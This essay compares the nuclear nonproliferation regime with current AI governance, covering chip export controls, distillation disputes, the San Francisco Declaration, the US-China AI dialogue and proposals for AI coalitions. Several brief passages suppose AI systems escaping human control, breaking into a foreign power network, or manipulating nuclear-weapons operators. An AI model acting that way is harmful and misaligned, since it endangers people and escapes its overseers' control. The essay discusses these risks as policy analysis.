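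Many of the states that mattered most stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists France and China, which already had the bomb, as well as Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Nearly every country has since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have, and North Korea left.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promised to require inspections of listed exports and to be careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material. The group held no full meeting between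 1978 and 1991, and some scholars think it had little effect until the 1990s.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Many accounts treat these arrangements either as a cartel, in which strong states force weak ones to comply, or as a grand bargain that most countries accept willingly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two in a formal model.

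The model has two superpowers and many other states. Most of the others prefer a world where no new states have nuclear weapons to one where many do, so they will hold back if they expect others to. A few want nuclear weapons whatever anyone else does. If those few succeed, their neighbours have a reason to follow, and mutual restraint breaks down. The superpowers can prevent this by coercing the few, but coercion takes so many resources that they can do it only if most states comply without it.

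Each superpower would like to give nuclear weapons to its own allies while the other holds back. But as Coe explains in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), if the United States lets its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union will do the same. Neither then gains much advantage over the other, and both lose influence over allies that no longer depend on them for protection. The two superpowers therefore do better if they both restrain allies and enemies alike.

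Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 states could build the bomb and that preventing its general spread is worth 60 units to each superpower. On the same scale, coercing one state is a burden of 5 units to each superpower if they act together, but 25 to a superpower acting alone, because the target can turn to the other superpower for help.

| States that must be coerced | Cost to each superpower acting together | Cost to one superpower acting alone | Result |
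|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 75 | Worthwhile only together |
| 10 | 50 | 250 | Barely worthwhile together |
| 20 | 100 | 500 | Not worthwhile |

Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and to other states' disadvantage. They argue that the superpowers did not reach it until the 1960s because each first had to learn what a nuclear-armed ally was like. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, then fell out with China. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

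The study uses documents from the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. It found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to every state, including those it only suspected of being interested. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric told President Johnson that American efforts to stop the spread could succeed only with Soviet help.

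In the late 1970s the Soviet Union noticed preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and told the United States, which pressed South Africa to cancel it. This case fits the theory especially well because a superpower shared intelligence with its main rival to restrain a third country. But Moscow sacrificed little, since it was already on bad terms with South Africa. South Africa also went on to build its bombs.

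### Objections to the theory

In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change. He thinks the superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

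Soviet behaviour in 1974 supports Nuti's argument. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test that year, because West Germany had already signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a nuclear India might help balance China. The United States made similar exceptions. So the superpowers colluded most firmly against states whose weapons they both feared, and much less when one of them needed the newcomer.

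In the 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues instead that American policy hardened after China's 1964 test because officials began to fear that one new nuclear state would lead to many more. Coe replies that Kennedy was already trying to restrain allies in 1961. Coe also asks why the United States could stop most states under a universal policy but could not have done so while exempting its friends. The Soviet response to those exemptions would explain the difference.

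Coe and Vaynman's model has more trouble explaining what happened after the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed. CSIS concludes that something besides collusion between two superpowers must hold the treaty together. The willing majority in the model could explain some of this, but the model does not specify how many great powers can collude.

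### When suppliers compete

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that when many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better technology with fewer conditions. The great powers, which she calls thwarters, try to prevent this by limiting what suppliers may sell.

Gheorghe argues that stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons is easiest when there is one great power and hardest when there are several, and that intense rivalry between great powers also makes it harder. The number of new nuclear states in each period fits this theory.

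| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in bitter rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, with better relations | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | One in 24 years |

Three periods are not much evidence, and the states that most wanted the bomb and could most easily build it would probably have got it first anyway. Still, Gheorghe's argument helps explain the timing. The superpowers had agreed on the treaty by 1968, but suppliers kept competing until India's test showed that their exports could help a country build a bomb. An agreement among the leading powers is not enough to stop newcomers if other countries can sell them the same technology.

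Gheorghe predicts that nuclear weapons will spread faster as the world shifts to having several great powers. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea tested one in 2006, so the prediction has not come true yet.

### Four ways to stop a newcomer

Nuclear powers have relied mainly on four instruments, often using several against the same state.

| Instrument | Cases where it helped | Cases where it failed or fell short |
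|---|---|---|
| Denying technology | South Korea | Pakistan |
| Guarantees and civil energy | West Germany, South Korea | France, Pakistan |
| Sanctions | South Korea, Taiwan, Iran for a time | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Military strikes | Syria | Iraq in 1981; Iran so far |

**Denying technology.** In the 1970s the United States pressed France to abandon sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and France eventually dropped both. South Korea gave up its programme. Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European companies. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, the historian Jayita Sarkar points out that much nuclear equipment also has civilian uses and that governments and companies were eager to sell it. Denial can delay a determined state but probably cannot stop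 one with capable engineers and willing sellers.

**Guarantees and civil energy.** An ally has less need for its own bomb if the United States promises to defend it. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) credits American policy with persuading or coercing West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. But keeping an ally non-nuclear can require larger concessions over time. As North Korea's arsenal grew, the United States had to offer South Korea more consultation on nuclear matters in 2023 in return for a renewed promise not to build the bomb. Coe thinks inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did.

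Help with nuclear energy gives a supplier influence only while the buyer has few alternatives. Anderson and colleagues report that the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but it settled for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions.

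**Sanctions.** In Miller's data, American sanctions against weapons programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14%. But Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), and again in the book, that this figure leaves out states that never started a programme because they expected sanctions. Suppose 20 states consider building the bomb. Fear of sanctions stops 12 of them, and sanctions later stop one of the other eight. The success rate of imposed sanctions is then 12.5%, although imposed or expected sanctions have stopped 13 of the 20 states.

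Miller finds that the threat of sanctions deters a state from seeking nuclear weapons if the state depends on the United States and believes the threat. Congress made the threat more believable by passing sanctions laws from the mid-1970s. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before those laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment, and backed down once they faced it. The evidence for deterrence is persuasive, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group date from the same decade and may also have discouraged states. Sarkar adds that presidents often waived the rules, as Jimmy Carter did to keep sending nuclear fuel to India.

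**Military strikes.** In Bas and Coe's model, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until the bomb seems close. Because it sees the programme imperfectly, it can wait too long or go to war over a programme that is far from producing a bomb. Both mistakes happened in Iraq. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq continued in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a bomb design and about 36 kg of highly enriched uranium, and experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons programmes, though UN inspectors reported no sign that they were active.

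Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, which the IAEA had largely missed, worked better. The programme depended on that one building, so it was unusually easy to destroy, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it.

Iran had several nuclear sites, many trained engineers and a stock of enriched uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. But Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day but never got there. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

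The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records an attack on the Natanz enrichment plant in March and a two-week ceasefire in April. In June the two sides reached an interim deal to end the war and reopen the strait (ABC News, *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US*, 2026). By July they were fighting again, after Iran struck commercial ships and the United States retaliated (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). Talks had stalled by late August.

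Experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs if it were processed further. The strikes have surely delayed Iran, but they also made outsiders lose their best view of what remained. Iran's government has survived two such campaigns and may want the bomb more than before. It is too early to say whether the delay was worth it.

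Rival great powers did not carry out any of these strikes together. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the 1981 attack. Only one or two countries at a time have used force, even when others shared the aim of keeping the target non-nuclear.

### What protected the successful newcomers

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb despite opposition from at least one superpower. They relied on different protections.

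| State | Help or tolerance from a great power | Secrecy | Deterrent before the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, about 1967 | France supplied the reactor; the United States later accepted the result | Misled American visitors and never announced a bomb | Strong conventional forces |
| India, tested 1974 | The Soviet Union did not object; the United States took little action | Hid its test preparations | A huge country with a large army |
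| Pakistan, late 1980s | China helped; the United States needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union | Smuggled equipment | An army able to strike India |
| North Korea, tested 2006 | China limited the pressure | Hid part of its programme | Artillery within range of Seoul |

Each of these states benefited from at least one great power that helped or looked away. Political scientist Vipin Narang calls this "sheltered pursuit". Pakistan is the clearest example. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Harold Brown, then the US defense secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

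Secrecy does not explain much. The United States knew about all four programmes before they produced a bomb, although uncertainty about their progress made it easier to put off a decision. Speed does not explain much either. North Korea tested a bomb three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had been working on one for decades.

The threat of conventional retaliation probably helped North Korea most. In 1994 President Clinton considered bombing its main reactor site, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea. Iran seemed to have similar protection. In 2020 it fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, causing 110 brain injuries, and President Trump chose not to respond with force. Anderson and colleagues saw this as a sign that American military threats had lost credibility. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that Iran could not rely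 on its missiles to prevent a war, although they could make one more damaging for its opponents.

Iran's partnerships with China and Russia did not prevent a war. China bought Iranian oil and promised investment, which weakened American sanctions, but neither country fought for Iran. A patron that will trade but not fight protects a state much better against sanctions than against military attack.

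Once a newcomer has the bomb, the nuclear powers usually stop trying to take it away and try to limit the consequences. The United States made deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or openly declare their weapons. In 2008 it went further and pushed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the group's rules, so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states could conclude that a newcomer may stop being excluded once it has the bomb and becomes useful to the existing powers.

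### A cartel or a bargain?

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty see it as a cartel of the strong. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons legally, and the same five hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. They have not disarmed as the other members hoped, and all five are modernising their arsenals. In 2019, President Erdogan of Turkey said he "cannot accept" that some countries have nuclear missiles but tell Turkey it cannot have them.

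The other reading is that most members get something they want, the assurance that their neighbours will not build the bomb. Gibbons cites a UN inquiry from 1962, before the treaty existed, in which reciprocity was an important reason for states without nuclear weapons to consider promising not to acquire them. Kaplow (2014) studied violations of the nonproliferation rules and found that a state's compliance depends on how well others have complied. A bargain would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would a cartel if unpunished violations showed that the enforcers were weak.

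Inspections under the treaty have had some effect. They helped to expose North Korea's and Iran's activities, and no country has built a bomb while under full treaty inspections. Sceptics argue that the treaty attracts only countries that never intended to build the bomb, which is hard to rule out because nobody can observe a world without the treaty.

Nonproliferation seems to me to have been part cartel and part bargain. A pure cartel would have had to coerce dozens of capable states, which was more than the superpowers could have managed, and a bargain alone gives them no way to deal with a state such as North Korea. The nuclear powers therefore achieved collective dominance only in a narrow sense. They kept most other states from getting nuclear weapons, largely because most of those states agreed to go without them. They did not gain general control over those states, and they often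 failed to stop the few that were determined to get the weapons and had a protector.

### The regime in 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. Perry World House reports that the conference ended in May 2026 without agreement on a final document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The treaty's obligations remain in force, but the failure shows how little the members can now agree on.

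Nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has seriously weakened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China once backed sanctions on North Korea and helped negotiate the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Russia now buys weapons from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine, opposes further pressure on them and shares technology with North Korea. China has called for lighter sanctions on North Korea since 2018 and now buys more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020.

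The United States has also damaged the arrangement. It left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying, and bombed Iran in 2025 during negotiations. A government considering a similar deal now has less reason to believe that compliance will protect it. Russia and China have less reason to use their influence to support agreements that Washington may abandon.

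The United States, Russia and China would all still lose something if nuclear weapons spread. New nuclear states near Russia and China could include American allies such as South Korea and Japan, and Washington would lose influence over any ally that no longer needed its protection. The Quincy Institute argues that this shared interest is strong enough to revive cooperation. It may be, but the United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in 1963, and it was not enough to make them act together against China.

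On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Russia and China, which had negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran alongside these four countries, did not join the demand.

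## What states are doing with AI now

The nuclear powers had the most success against newcomers when rivals among them agreed on which countries to restrain. In AI, the United States is mainly trying to hold back China, its closest rival, though the two governments have also begun to discuss shared dangers.

### Who holds the inputs

No country makes everything that frontier AI requires. The United States has most of the computing power and the best models, but its companies depend on chips from Taiwan, whose factories depend on machines from the Netherlands.

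| Input | Leading holders |
|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | United States about 75%, China about 15% |
| Notable AI models released in 2024 | United States 40, China 15, Europe 3 |
| Design of AI chips | United States, led by Nvidia |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, led by TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | South Korea, then the United States |
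| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker |
| Refined rare earths, used in magnets and electronics | China |

The computing shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), and the model counts from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The shares are only a rough guide to the balance, because Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 systems, which they think represent only 10–20% of the world's total. The shares are also dated. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, so machines built since March 2025 may well have more total computing power than the ones they counted.

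The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, and either country may have better unreleased ones. The value of such a lead depends on how fast AI capability is growing.

According to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China could lead the world in developing large language models by 2030, but expects the United States to stay ahead in the most powerful base models.

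### Controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chip-making equipment in 2023. This arrangement resembles the early nuclear suppliers' group in that a few exporters can withhold something very hard to replace. But that group included both superpowers, while the chip controls mainly target one of the two leading AI powers.

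The controls have slowed Chinese chip-making but not stopped it. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made on older imported machines. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's own chips were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent is defending the government's policy, so his estimate is not independent evidence.

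China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent reported few orders. One explanation is that Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, even if they are worse. That would help China's chip industry in the long run but hold back its AI developers now.

Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

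The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12. The slower schedule would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's lag even if losing access did not make each new model worse. This is a forecast, and the rule is too recent for anyone to have observed a delay.

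Chips also reach China despite the controls. The South Korean broadcaster YTN reported that Chinese companies had obtained at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI chips through a single network, according to an item published alongside EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of the largest AI supercomputer they knew of in March 2025 at about $7 billion, so that network alone may have supplied enough chips for a similar machine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smuggling is happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

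The controls still have some effect despite evasion on this scale, because smuggled chips presumably cost more and arrive late. But the evasion suggests that the United States cannot enforce the controls alone. The chips pass through other countries, whose governments would have to inspect cargo and question buyers to enforce an American policy.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives a developer that is behind some of the benefit of computing power it lacks. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

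Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so the main restriction on Chinese companies is contractual. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

Sources in the Reuters article also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking distillation should widen the gap noticeably if the official is right, but it will change little if Chinese developers' own research matters more. Either way, distillation is more useful for following than for overtaking, because somebody has to build the stronger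 model first.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed an accord to protect the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department published the official text as the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. Some reports counted nine governments because the list InternetUA took from the Financial Times left out Singapore.

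Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration at length. In it, the signatories call for protecting sensitive technology, including materials and know-how, that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They also call for protecting infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and for stronger enforcement of their national policies against "undue access, influence or control". Five proposed working groups would deal with innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

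The accord grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 with seven signatories, listed in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then, Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean cites critics who call it unfocused and non-binding, and who question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

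As the group grew, the language of its declaration apparently became milder. The original, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, referred to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". The same clause in a copy the Lithuanian government published in September 2026 does not contain that phrase. Countries that trade heavily with China can sign a vaguer text more easily, but it also commits them to less.

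The San Francisco Declaration does not name China either, though few people doubt that it is meant to exclude China. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). It argued that excluding China would raise costs and lose the signatories' own companies a market.

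So far there is no evidence that the accord has denied China anything. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its most obvious weakness is that Taiwan and the Netherlands, which hold the two positions in the chip supply chain that are hardest to replace, had not signed when the State Department announced it. An American official expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within about a week, according to InternetUA. The Dutch already control ASML's exports, so their missing signature matters less for chipmaking machines than for any common policy the group might adopt later.

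Funding is another weakness. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it the government had committed or spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama. The system would check shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag suspicious ones and let trusted shippers through faster. This spending is the most relevant to smuggling, but its maximum is less than 1% of the value of the chips that reportedly passed through that one network.

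Nine governments signed a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as posted by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits them to common methods for testing frontier models, warnings about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It does not try to keep any country from acquiring AI. Nine companies also signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japan and Britain signed both declarations, but neither the United States nor China signed the one in Paris.

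### The American dialogue with China

While it was tightening controls, the United States was also negotiating with China. Officials from both countries discussed AI in September 2026, just before Xi's three-day visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit produced agreements to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

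The United States and China announced their dialogue on AI under different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American one calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense, and an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary model.

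Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, but it would also reveal what the model could do. Without agreed rules on what to report, a government may therefore stay silent when the information is most valuable.

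The two militaries were also due to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum may do more than the AI channel to prevent an accidental war, because officers could use it whether or not AI had caused the emergency.

The incident channel was still only planned on 10 November, when Bessent gave more detail in a speech. Each government would quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models, EconoTimes reported. Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment. That would be useful for safety, but it falls well short of letting foreign inspectors examine the models.

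Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. The commitment seems to apply to major military operations, and is wider than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 commitment on the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026). An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by an AI system is "involved", and a foreign government could not easily check whether the officer had considered the targets before approving them.

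The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The published accounts of these meetings mention no limits on computing power, training or model capabilities, and no inspections or penalties for breaking a promise. The United States did not agree to relax its chip controls, and China did not agree to stop distillation. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI. He also said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

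### Limits on third countries

No published statement from the September or November meetings proposes that the United States and China jointly restrict AI in other countries. Each government has separately proposed restrictions that would affect other countries.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the broadest restriction, a rule that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips but exempted 18 allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main requirements took effect. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would all have faced caps. Washington has since recruited all five to the San Francisco Declaration, where they make up more than half of America's partners.

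The remote-access rule still restricts data centres in third countries, but only to stop Chinese customers from using their computing power. It is not aimed at, for example, a Malaysian company training a model for Malaysians.

Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to China's export control list. EconoTimes reports that they justified this partly by the risk of AI escaping human control or spreading improperly. Such controls could deny technology to any foreign buyer, including friendly ones. China might also use them as a bargaining tool. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the two governments were still negotiating over supplies in September 2026.

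After the September summit, the two governments both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, ABC News reported. They have issued no comparable statement about any country's AI programme.

### Two blocs or joint control?

The table applies the earlier conditions for a lasting coalition to both possibilities.

| Condition | American-led group | United States and China |
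|---|---|---|
| Shared gain from exclusion | Strong for Washington, weaker for members that trade heavily with China | Uncertain while no third country is close to either |
| Benefits they can divide | Chips, investment and market access | Tariff cuts and chip licences, but not first place in AI |
| Early detection of cheating | Export records and planned cargo checks, but large-scale smuggling | No inspections announced |
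| Affordable enforcement | Unclear budget, with much of the work left to each member | No joint enforcement yet |
| Safety from each other | Good, and several members rely on American protection | Good on nuclear attack while both can retaliate |

The evidence for rival blocs is mostly what governments have done. The United States restricts access to chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power, and its allies have joined it in restricting the machines. China is building its own chip industry and has retaliated by restricting rare earths. Nordhaus's model of climate clubs assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it presented as open to all countries.

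"Blocs" is still too strong a word. The American group is a loose network around one large power, and its members have promised little. It includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so it is not the coalition of democracies that Anthropic and others have argued for. China's proposed organisation would bring partners together but would not obviously exclude anyone.

The evidence for joint control is thinner and consists mostly of talk. Both governments accept that some AI dangers threaten them equally, and both have considered restricting the spread of AI technology. Early contacts may still matter. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year Khrushchev refused to discuss action against the Chinese bomb, and by 1968 they had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But two states that fear an accident can set up a hotline without wanting to restrain the same outsiders.

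According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers began to collude only after France and China got nuclear weapons. No third country's progress in AI has yet alarmed the United States and China in the same way, and for now each has more to fear from the other than from any newcomer. If a third country built a frontier model that frightened them both, their interests might quickly converge, especially if the model could be copied.

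The clearest sign against joint control is that the United States is using AI technology to win allies. Under the nuclear arrangement, each superpower refused the bomb even to its own allies. The Lithuanian copy of the Pax Silica declaration, by contrast, promises to try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. Beijing's newspaper says AI governance cannot be "defined and limited by a few countries". A government moving towards joint control would start withholding its best AI from its own partners, or warn its rival about a third country's project, as Moscow did over South Africa's planned nuclear test. Neither government has publicly done either.

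## Draft plans for AI coalitions

No government has adopted a plan for keeping advanced AI from outsiders, but researchers and one leading AI company have published several. The plans differ on who should run the coalition: a group of democracies, the United States and China together, the middle powers, or the partners in a jointly owned project. Readers can judge from a draft what its writers want and whether its parts fit together, but not whether governments would sign it or keep to it.

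### A bloc of democracies

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies join forces to gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. They would build AI quickly, secure their supply of chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to their adversaries. AI would make them militarily superior, and they would share its benefits with any country that backed them. Eventually their adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

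Amodei specified the coalition's terms in June 2026. Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely, share intelligence, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The bloc would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it covered the world.

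This resembles Nordhaus's climate club, but joining would require far more of some states than others. A democracy might need to pass a few laws, while a one-party state would have to give up surveillance that its leaders may think keeps them in power. Such a state might prefer to stay out and go without the chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) aims for a 12-to-24-month AI lead over China by 2028, about two to three times Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap since 2023. Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, close data centres outside China to Chinese developers, and deter distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing and to attract partners, whose purchases would extend the lead. Anthropic would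 also profit from holding back its Chinese competitors.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that denying China chips will slow it for no more than a few years, because China will learn to make its own. Democracies could use those years to develop AI more carefully and still stay ahead of China.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with much more powerful AI. Such a country might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also attack with swarms of drones and gamble that its victim would not start a nuclear war in response. Amodei lists these possibilities as reasons for democracies not to fall behind, but Chinese planners could read them as what the bloc might do to China. By Fearon's and Powell's logic, the more they believed this and the bigger the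 bloc's lead, the stronger their reason to act before that lead became decisive.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the 2024 plan in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that if democracies race, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides lose no matter who finishes first. Amodei thinks that nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop, and that a comfortable lead would let democracies be careful. Both could be right, since a lead gives the leader time to be careful, but trying to get one makes the rival hurry. A bloc that got 24 months ahead would still have to choose to slow down, which Amodei leaves to regulation within the democracies.

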